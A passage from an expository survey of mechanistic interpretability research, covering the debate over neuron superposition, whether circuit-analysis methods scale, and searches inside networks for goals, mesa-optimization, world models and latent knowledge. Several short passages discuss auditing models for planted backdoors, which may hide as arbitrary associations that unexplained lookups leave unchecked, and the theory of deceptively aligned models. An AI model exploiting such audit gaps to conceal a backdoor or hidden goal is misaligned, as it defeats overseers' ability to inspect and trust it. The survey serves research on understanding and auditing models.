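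They gave two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders. First, researchers had compared learned features with the MLP's output instead of the neuron activations inside it. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but nothing similar applies to the individual numbers in the output. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, earlier work had used a noisier method of estimating influence, and a better one removed the rest of the autoencoders' advantage.

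This makes it harder to argue that circuits require an autoencoder. But a circuit can be small even if its parts are hard to understand, and agreement in sentences built from a few templates is a narrow task. Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task, naming the capital of a given city's state. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

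In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata worked with Olah on the original circuits research at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's two poles are its positive and negative activations, so a neuron with a different job for each counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

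The essay also reinterprets the evidence that led researchers to superposition. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah thought this stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share.

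His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done so. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. The result may not carry over to language models, because they probably have many more rare features than an image classifier, and superposition works best for rare features.

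Cammarata attributes the difference from the 2023 ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0, to better tools and newer models. He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how the neuron got its meanings, but someone who saw only the trained neuron would still have to discover that it has more than one.

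In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. They interpreted this vector with the J-lens, which estimates how a change in the residual stream would affect the model's later output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B was active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributed "John" in both cases.

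Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results suggest that many neurons have a more consistent effect than their inputs imply, though the inputs are still complex. Someone monitoring a model for help with hacking couldn't tell from the "John" neuron alone whether the model was about to name a password cracker or an apostle. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the J-lens's averages, and describe an improved version of the lens.

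### The case that superposition remains

Several researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who regarded it as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with most neurons having a single function, since researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still understand little of what the neurons do together.

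A more specific objection is that superposition predicts much of what Cammarata found. In the toy networks of 2022, the strongest activations of many neurons came from a single feature, and the weaker ones from others. A researcher who concentrates on strong activations could therefore conclude that each neuron represents a single feature, even in a network with extensive superposition. Bricken and colleagues had sampled the whole range of activation for this reason, so their ratings and Cammarata's estimate partly measure different things.

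Goodfire answers that the weak activations hardly matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that a neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

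The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, the share was 12% once the group included an expert that is always active. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts. These results don't refute the claim that each neuron has one job, but they mean a full account of one prediction by a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

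A fairer comparison would use neurons and autoencoder features from the same model. Researchers would agree in advance how to treat weak activations and what counts as one job. One team would describe the units, and another would use only those descriptions to predict the effects of changing the units, including when activations are weak. inneratom-ai plans a study to test the 90% estimate directly.

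The answer may also differ between parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise and partly because the residual stream needs much more compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. No more than 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so most of the neurons' output directions have to overlap with others. Even if every neuron had only one function, researchers who use linear probes or steering vectors on the residual stream would still be working with overlapping directions.

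## Whether the methods scale

Saying that a method "scales" can mean that researchers can run it on a large model, or that they can use it to explain a large share of what the model does. A team that follows one skill through a model with 70 billion weights has shown that its tools run at that size, but it may have explained only a tiny part of the model. Tracing even one prediction through hundreds of thousands of neurons would be hard, and a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes.

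Four projects in 2023 tried to go beyond early work on circuits in toy networks and GPT-2 small. Two looked for a mechanism in a much larger model, one tried to describe every neuron in a model, and one tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up facts.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions because smaller models in the same family can't answer them in the usual format. On MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, the version with 7 billion weights picked the right letter 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Chinchilla did so 68% of the time. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers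 instead of the letters, so it seems able to identify some correct answers without matching them to their letters.

The team studied only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it identifies the right answer. They measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the right letter, and found that 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive effects. They then used activation patching to replace the outputs of all 45 at once with those from a question that had a different answer. This recovered most of the model's normal performance on that other question.

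The most interesting components were the "correct letter heads". If the right answer is the third option, these heads seem to work as follows.

1. Heads in earlier layers bring information about the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt.
2. There, a correct letter head forms a query that roughly means "third item in the list".
3. The keys at A, B, C and D represent their places in the list, so the query matches C.
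4. The head copies C to the output.

The researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads worse at these questions. They changed the prompts to check whether the three dimensions represented a place in a list.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the options | The three-dimensional version still worked |
| No introductory sentence | The three-dimensional version still worked |
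| Random letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | It recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads seemed not to help |

The heads therefore use something like an option's place in the list, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues described what the heads do in a few lines of code but warned that this was a first approximation. They expected the details it left out to matter for odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. This is a serious limitation for safety, because an explanation that holds only on ordinary prompts adds little to what testing the model on those prompts would show.

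The standard tools ran on a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. They were much more useful for finding which components mattered than for establishing what information those components used. Some results were confusing. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once the rest of the network could respond, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this.

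### Searching for an algorithm in Alpaca

Lieberum and colleagues found the components first and then tried to work out what those components computed. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which automates looking for the algorithm. The method worked perfectly on small networks trained for a single task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion weights.

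Alpaca was told to say "Yes" only if an item costs between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55, and was then given a price. One possible algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit, checks whether it is below the upper limit, and says "Yes" if both are true. If Alpaca uses this algorithm, it should be possible to transfer the result of one check from one prompt to another.

If a base prompt has a price of $1.00 and a source prompt has a price of $9.50, the right answer to both is "No". The base price fails the lower-bound check but passes the upper-bound check, and the source price does the opposite. If researchers replace the result of the base's lower-bound check with the source's, both checks pass and the algorithm outputs "Yes". An intervention that only copied the source's answer would give "No", so this is a fairly demanding test.

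To run the same test on Alpaca, researchers have to know where it stores the result of the check, which may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The search finds the place by trial and error:

1. Run Alpaca on both prompts and take the vector at the same layer and position from each, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix $R$, which describes them in terms of a new set of directions.
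3. Replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotate the result back:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\left[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

4. Let Alpaca finish from $h^{*}$ and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to make the two agree more often, and repeat with other pairs.

Here $m$ is 1 for each coordinate to replace and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. In the original method, researchers had to choose how many coordinates to replace. Wu and colleagues made the search learn this too. Alpaca's own weights stay fixed.

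Each of the four algorithms tested would solve the task perfectly. Agreement is the share of swaps after which Alpaca and the algorithm gave the same answer, at the layer and position where this share was highest.

| Proposed algorithm | Agreement | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result of the lower check only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Store the results of both checks | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
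| Compare the price with the middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Store the whole range as one item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca itself answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the first two algorithms did about as well as one could expect. The two are compatible, since one is a less detailed version of the other. The rotation Wu and colleagues had learned for one price range worked equally well on another. It also still worked when they added irrelevant text to the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No".

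These checks were necessary because $R$ contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, enough for the search to find meaningless patterns. When Wu and colleagues ran the search on a network with random weights, agreement reached 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Agreement fell to zero on the tests with changed prompts. Later that year, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and the search may also be vulnerable to this problem.

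The method runs on large models, but it can find only algorithms that somebody has thought of. Four candidate algorithms were enough for a question about prices, but nobody could write down the candidates for most of what a language model does, let alone for deception. Even in the price task, the result does not show how Alpaca compares two numbers.

### GPT-4 as the explainer

OpenAI tried to explain neurons without relying on human hypotheses. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure.

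1. Explain. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text. GPT-4 sees the 20 that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation such as "years, specifically four-digit years".
2. Simulate. GPT-4 gets only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

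$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they are no help. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The average in one of the earlier layers was only 0.147. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

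The scores rose slowly as the explaining model became more capable, but fell sharply as the model under study became larger. Using neurons as the units to explain may have been part of the problem. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. But they had optimised those directions for the score, so the higher average doesn't show that the model uses them.

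Even a high score can be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of this explanation is wrong. The scoring text consists of five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, so the mistake will show only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, the probability of this is

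$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

which is about 0.5% if one passage in a thousand mentions 2001. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8, using text written to expose such mistakes. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words and phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of what the neurons responded to. They also tested whether the explanations could help someone change the model's behaviour. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". They ran the model on such sentences with some neurons set to the values they have when the sentence names a different country. If those neurons represent the country, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as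 well as choosing them at random.

Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by GPT-4's explanations, so useful neurons existed and the explanations mostly failed to identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron was enough. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's new estimate that most neurons have one main function, because many neurons could share the same function.

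### Athletes and their sports

Lieberum and colleagues had left open how Chinchilla arrives at the right answer. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind that December, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied a simple case of this problem. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, can complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The researchers chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model could name correctly.

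They succeeded in dividing the task into three stages, which the second post describes:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLPs in the next five layers look up the athlete. After that, a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream.
3. Later attention heads, especially one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

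The last stage was easy to simplify. When the researchers replaced it with a probe built from the layer 16 head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the attention heads from the second stage and stopped after its five MLPs, accuracy was still 85%. This isolated the lookup in a fairly small part of the model, so they could concentrate on how it worked.

The lookup has to respond to combinations of names. Suppose instead that the model gave each first name a score $u$ and each surname a score $v$, and answered "basketball" whenever the sum exceeded some threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so both of their sums would have to exceed it. But

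$$[u_{\text{Michael}} + v_{\text{Jordan}}] + [u_{\text{Tim}} + v_{\text{Duncan}}] = [u_{\text{Michael}} + v_{\text{Duncan}}] + [u_{\text{Tim}} + v_{\text{Jordan}}]$$

so at least one sum on the right would exceed it too. The model would then have to believe that Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan plays basketball.

The third post, also from Google DeepMind, reports several results that rule out the simplest solution. In that solution, individual neurons would detect a full name, activating only when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, and then supply everything the model knows about that person. If this were how the model worked, the MLPs would work independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about Michael Jordan, but when the researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on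 nine facts, the effects on different facts were almost unrelated.

They also considered a two-step process in which the first MLPs turn each name into an arbitrary code, so that two people called Michael no longer look alike, and later MLPs look up the code. In that case, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance in the early layers and then improve suddenly, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly. The early layers did partly break the additive structure, so a weaker version of the idea could be true, but the researchers found that version extremely hard to test.

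One neuron did seem to have a clear role. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and removing it made the model noticeably worse at identifying baseball players. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

After six or seven months of full-time work in total, the team essentially gave up on explaining the lookup and concluded that there may be little to explain. Modular addition follows a rule, so a network that learns the rule has to represent its steps. But knowing Tim Duncan's name and sport doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. A network has to memorise such facts separately, and nothing in training favours storing them in a form that people can read.

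Nanda and colleagues took this as evidence against trying to reverse-engineer everything in a model. They recommended treating this kind of lookup as a black box and studying how the model represents the resulting facts and uses them in later layers. This is sensible for facts about athletes but riskier for an audit, because a backdoor can also be an arbitrary association between a particular phrase and a harmful action. Researchers who leave the lookup unexplained can study the associations they know about, but they can't show that there are no others. The team acknowledged that it might be hard to verify that one had found all the facts.

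Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) later found, in *Summing Up The Facts*, that models answer such prompts by adding up the contributions of several independent mechanisms. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead constructed MLPs that store a given set of facts. Their work shows one way an MLP can store facts, but a trained model may do it differently.

### Circuit tracing

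Anthropic's method of 2025 can produce a partial explanation for almost any prompt, without a hypothesis in advance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large set of learned features, few of which are active at once. But instead of reconstructing activations, it predicts what the MLPs will output. Features in one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

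$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations in layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. To explain a model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers then take these steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. Add an error term wherever the prediction is wrong, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The new model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
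3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With the attention patterns fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the least important features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms and preserves about 80% of the behaviour.
5. Group similar features by hand, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

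*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut that went directly from Dallas to Austin.

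Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. This is much broader than the work on Chinchilla, which covered one part of one skill. But the researchers judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the share of prompts doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they can explain.

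Because the method fixes the attention patterns, its explanations show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For an induction head, this omits the interesting part, which is how the head finds the earlier copy of the current token. The error terms also leave part of the model's computation unexplained, as they do for sparse autoencoders. Without error terms or fixed attention, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on a sample that excluded the tokens the original was most confident about.

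Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for popular open models. Arora and colleagues' later results with neurons suggest that researchers may not always need a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train.

### Agents that run their own experiments

People still have to read the graphs, and even a reduced one can have tens of thousands of connections. Agents might do some of this work. In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 wrote one explanation from a fixed set of examples. MAIA, an agent from 2024 that Atkinson and Feucht describe, can test hypotheses about a neuron in an image network by generating or editing pictures, measuring how the neuron responds, and planning the next experiment. For artificial neurons with known functions, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people. MAIA also identified neurons that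 recognised dog breeds regardless of the background, and a classifier that used only those neurons did better on new pictures than one that used all the neurons.

By 2026, Tigges and colleagues were using agents to describe neurons in a model with 35 billion weights. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six main research directions, and discuss guardrails for it and ways to combine it with human analysis. Automation makes explanations easy to produce, so the main difficulty becomes checking them. Huang and colleagues found serious errors in explanations that an automatic score had rated highly, and an agent that seems to rediscover a published circuit may be reproducing it from training data. Agents would provide convincing evidence if they explained mechanisms nobody has published and their predictions held when someone else intervened on the model.

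### What would count as explaining a whole model

An explanation of a whole model would have to work as a replacement for it. It would include the features, the connections between them, the rules that determine where each attention head attends, and tables of whatever the model has memorised. It couldn't use error terms or reuse attention patterns from the original. Greenblatt's standard, that the replacement should perform as well as a model trained with 90% of the original's training computation, is a reasonable threshold for performance.

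People, or AI systems that people have good reason to trust, would also have to be able to use the explanation, because an exact copy of the model would pass a test of performance alone. They should be able to predict, from only the descriptions of the parts, what happens when someone changes a part chosen at random, including on unusual prompts like the ones that exposed the gaps in the account of Chinchilla. The tables of memorised facts would have to be complete enough to reveal a planted backdoor.

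No published explanation of a language model comes close to this. A more realistic next result would be for circuit tracing to explain most prompts in a random sample, as assessed by outside judges. So far, it has explained a quarter of the prompts its developers tried.

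## Whether networks contain what the theory described

Researchers can look for one thing in a network without explaining the whole network. Alignment theorists had described several things that a trained network might contain: an objective of its own, a search for ways to achieve it, a model of the world, and knowledge that it doesn't report. From late 2022, researchers looked for each of these, mostly using networks or tasks simple enough for the results to be clear.

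### A network that looks for cheese

Turner's group looked for goals in a network with 3.5 million weights that controls a mouse in a maze (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*). Lauro Langosco and others had trained the network on 100,000 random mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. As with the agent that reaches red doors, good performance in training couldn't show whether the network had learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

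Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some point. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers allowed for how many steps the mouse would have to walk. Seeing cheese nearby therefore seems to trigger cheese-seeking. Going to the corner wouldn't have reliably earned the reward in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the block. The network seems to have learned several tendencies that apply in different situations, which doesn't fit the theorists' picture of a single objective very well.

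The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works roughly like a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the mouse's route mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

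When the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and putting real cheese in the chosen place worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

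They also tried steering vectors. They ran the network with the mouse at its starting position, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and took the difference between the activations:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = a_{\text{with cheese}} - a_{\text{without cheese}}$$

Subtracting this vector often made the mouse ignore the cheese. At the starting position this is guaranteed, because the subtraction gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The same vector also kept working as the mouse moved, and sometimes worked in other mazes, which was not guaranteed. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse when the researchers added it, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. If these vectors simply measured how strongly the network pursued each goal, they should have worked in both directions.

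It is also unclear whether the channels represent a goal. If someone tells you that a shop has moved, you will walk to a different place but still want the same things. Editing channel 55 may likewise change where the network represents the cheese as being, without affecting whatever makes it go to cheese. Wentworth's plan to retarget a network's search requires changing what the network pursues, and the maze experiments come close to doing that only if a place in a maze counts as a goal.

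### An optimization step inside a prediction

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for optimization inside a network. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in a sequence of vectors. In the simplest version, a matrix $W$ turns each vector into the next, apart from some noise:

$$s_{t+1} = W s_t + \text{noise}$$

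Every sequence has a new random $W$, so the network can't memorise the answer and has to work it out from the sequence so far. One way to do this is to start with a guess $\Phi$ for the matrix and improve it by gradient descent on the error

$$L(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{j+1} - \Phi s_j \rVert^2$$

If $\Phi$ starts at zero, one step of size $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} s_{j+1}\,(s_j \cdot s_t)$$

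An attention head without the softmax can compute this. Its query is the current vector, its keys are the earlier vectors, and its values are the vectors that followed them.

In the sequence 4, 2, 1, each number is half the one before. The sum is $2 \times (4 \times 1) + 1 \times (2 \times 1) = 10$, so with $\eta = 0.04$ the prediction is $0.04 \times 10 = 0.4$. The correct next number is 0.5, and a second step would bring the prediction to 0.48.

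Training produced this algorithm without anyone building it into the networks. One-layer networks without a softmax learned weights that carry out one gradient step almost exactly. Six-layer versions performed almost exactly like six steps of a more refined method, which also rescales the inputs so that the error falls faster. The evidence is less direct for ordinary transformers, which have softmax attention and MLPs. Their errors fell with the length of the sequence much as the theory predicts, and linear probes could predict the next item more accurately from later layers, but a different algorithm might produce similar results.

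*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer with linear attention learns to perform a single step of gradient descent, provided that the first item in each training sequence comes from a suitable distribution. That step recovers the true pattern in the data only under a stronger condition.

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned algorithm a mesa-optimizer. It fits part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because training produced a network that itself reduces an error. But the algorithm adjusts a small predictive model that lasts only as long as the sequence, in a number of steps that depends on the number of layers, and it doesn't compare actions or plans. Its objective is also prediction error, the same as in training, whereas the theorists worried about objectives that differ from the training objective.

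The networks' internal objective did not quite match the task when the researchers gave the trained networks sequences that alternated between inputs and answers, as in $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The networks had learned to treat each item as the cause of the next, so they learned from the meaningless pair $y_1, x_2$ as well as from the real pairs. Their predictions briefly got worse before they improved. Adding a trained separator token between examples helped considerably. This is a small example of an internal objective that suited the training data and was wrong elsewhere, but it involves no preference about the world and no resistance to correction. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a toy model of mesa-optimization and say that more work is needed outside such controlled settings.

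### Othello without a board

A deceptively aligned model would need to understand its situation, so the theory assumes that networks can learn a model of the world. In 2022 many people doubted that predicting text could produce such a model, since a network might instead memorise statistical patterns. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Othello, a board game in which a player turns over the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of the player's own. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours.

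They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the network never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. When they trained it without any games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%, which memorising whole games can't explain.

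Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which was not much better than they did on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. They were wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, so the probes weren't working out the board on their own.

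To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, where mistakes fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training data contained nothing like these boards, so the result is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from its representation of the board.

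Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, that Othello-GPT linearly represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Earlier researchers had probed for whether the disc was black or white, and the failure of their linear probes had seemed to be a problem for the idea that features are directions. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is, so no single direction can mean "black" on every turn. A nonlinear probe can recover the color by combining ownership with whose turn it is.

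| Probe | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Nanda and colleagues could now edit the network's board by adding a vector to the residual stream. Turning over a disc this way led to an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as with the more complicated method. Removing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the more complicated method. They also worked out part of how the network builds its board. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already been played, and some heads attend only to every other move, which separates one player's moves from the other's.

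The board doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. A larger share of the empty squares are legal moves later in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

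*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows why probe results call for caution. A one-layer Othello model predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations. But editing the board representation in those activations didn't change the model's moves in the expected way. A model with four layers and one head per layer did respond to the edits.

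Othello-GPT supports Wentworth's hope that networks and people will learn similar concepts, since the network learned to represent a board it was never shown. But this almost perfect representation looked poor when researchers searched for it using slightly wrong categories. The rules of Othello helped them find the right ones, and they have nothing comparable for a concept such as what a user intends.

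### Knowledge a model doesn't state

ARC's problem of eliciting latent knowledge is harder than reading a board state from a network, because researchers might not know the right answers themselves. A year after ARC's report, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find a direction for truth without labelled examples in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share, in that the negation of a true statement is false.

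Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, works as follows.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and store the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the two groups no longer differ simply because of their last word.
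4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No".

Training the probe minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term requires one of the probabilities to be close to zero. The table gives the loss for four possible outputs on the question about cats.

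| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

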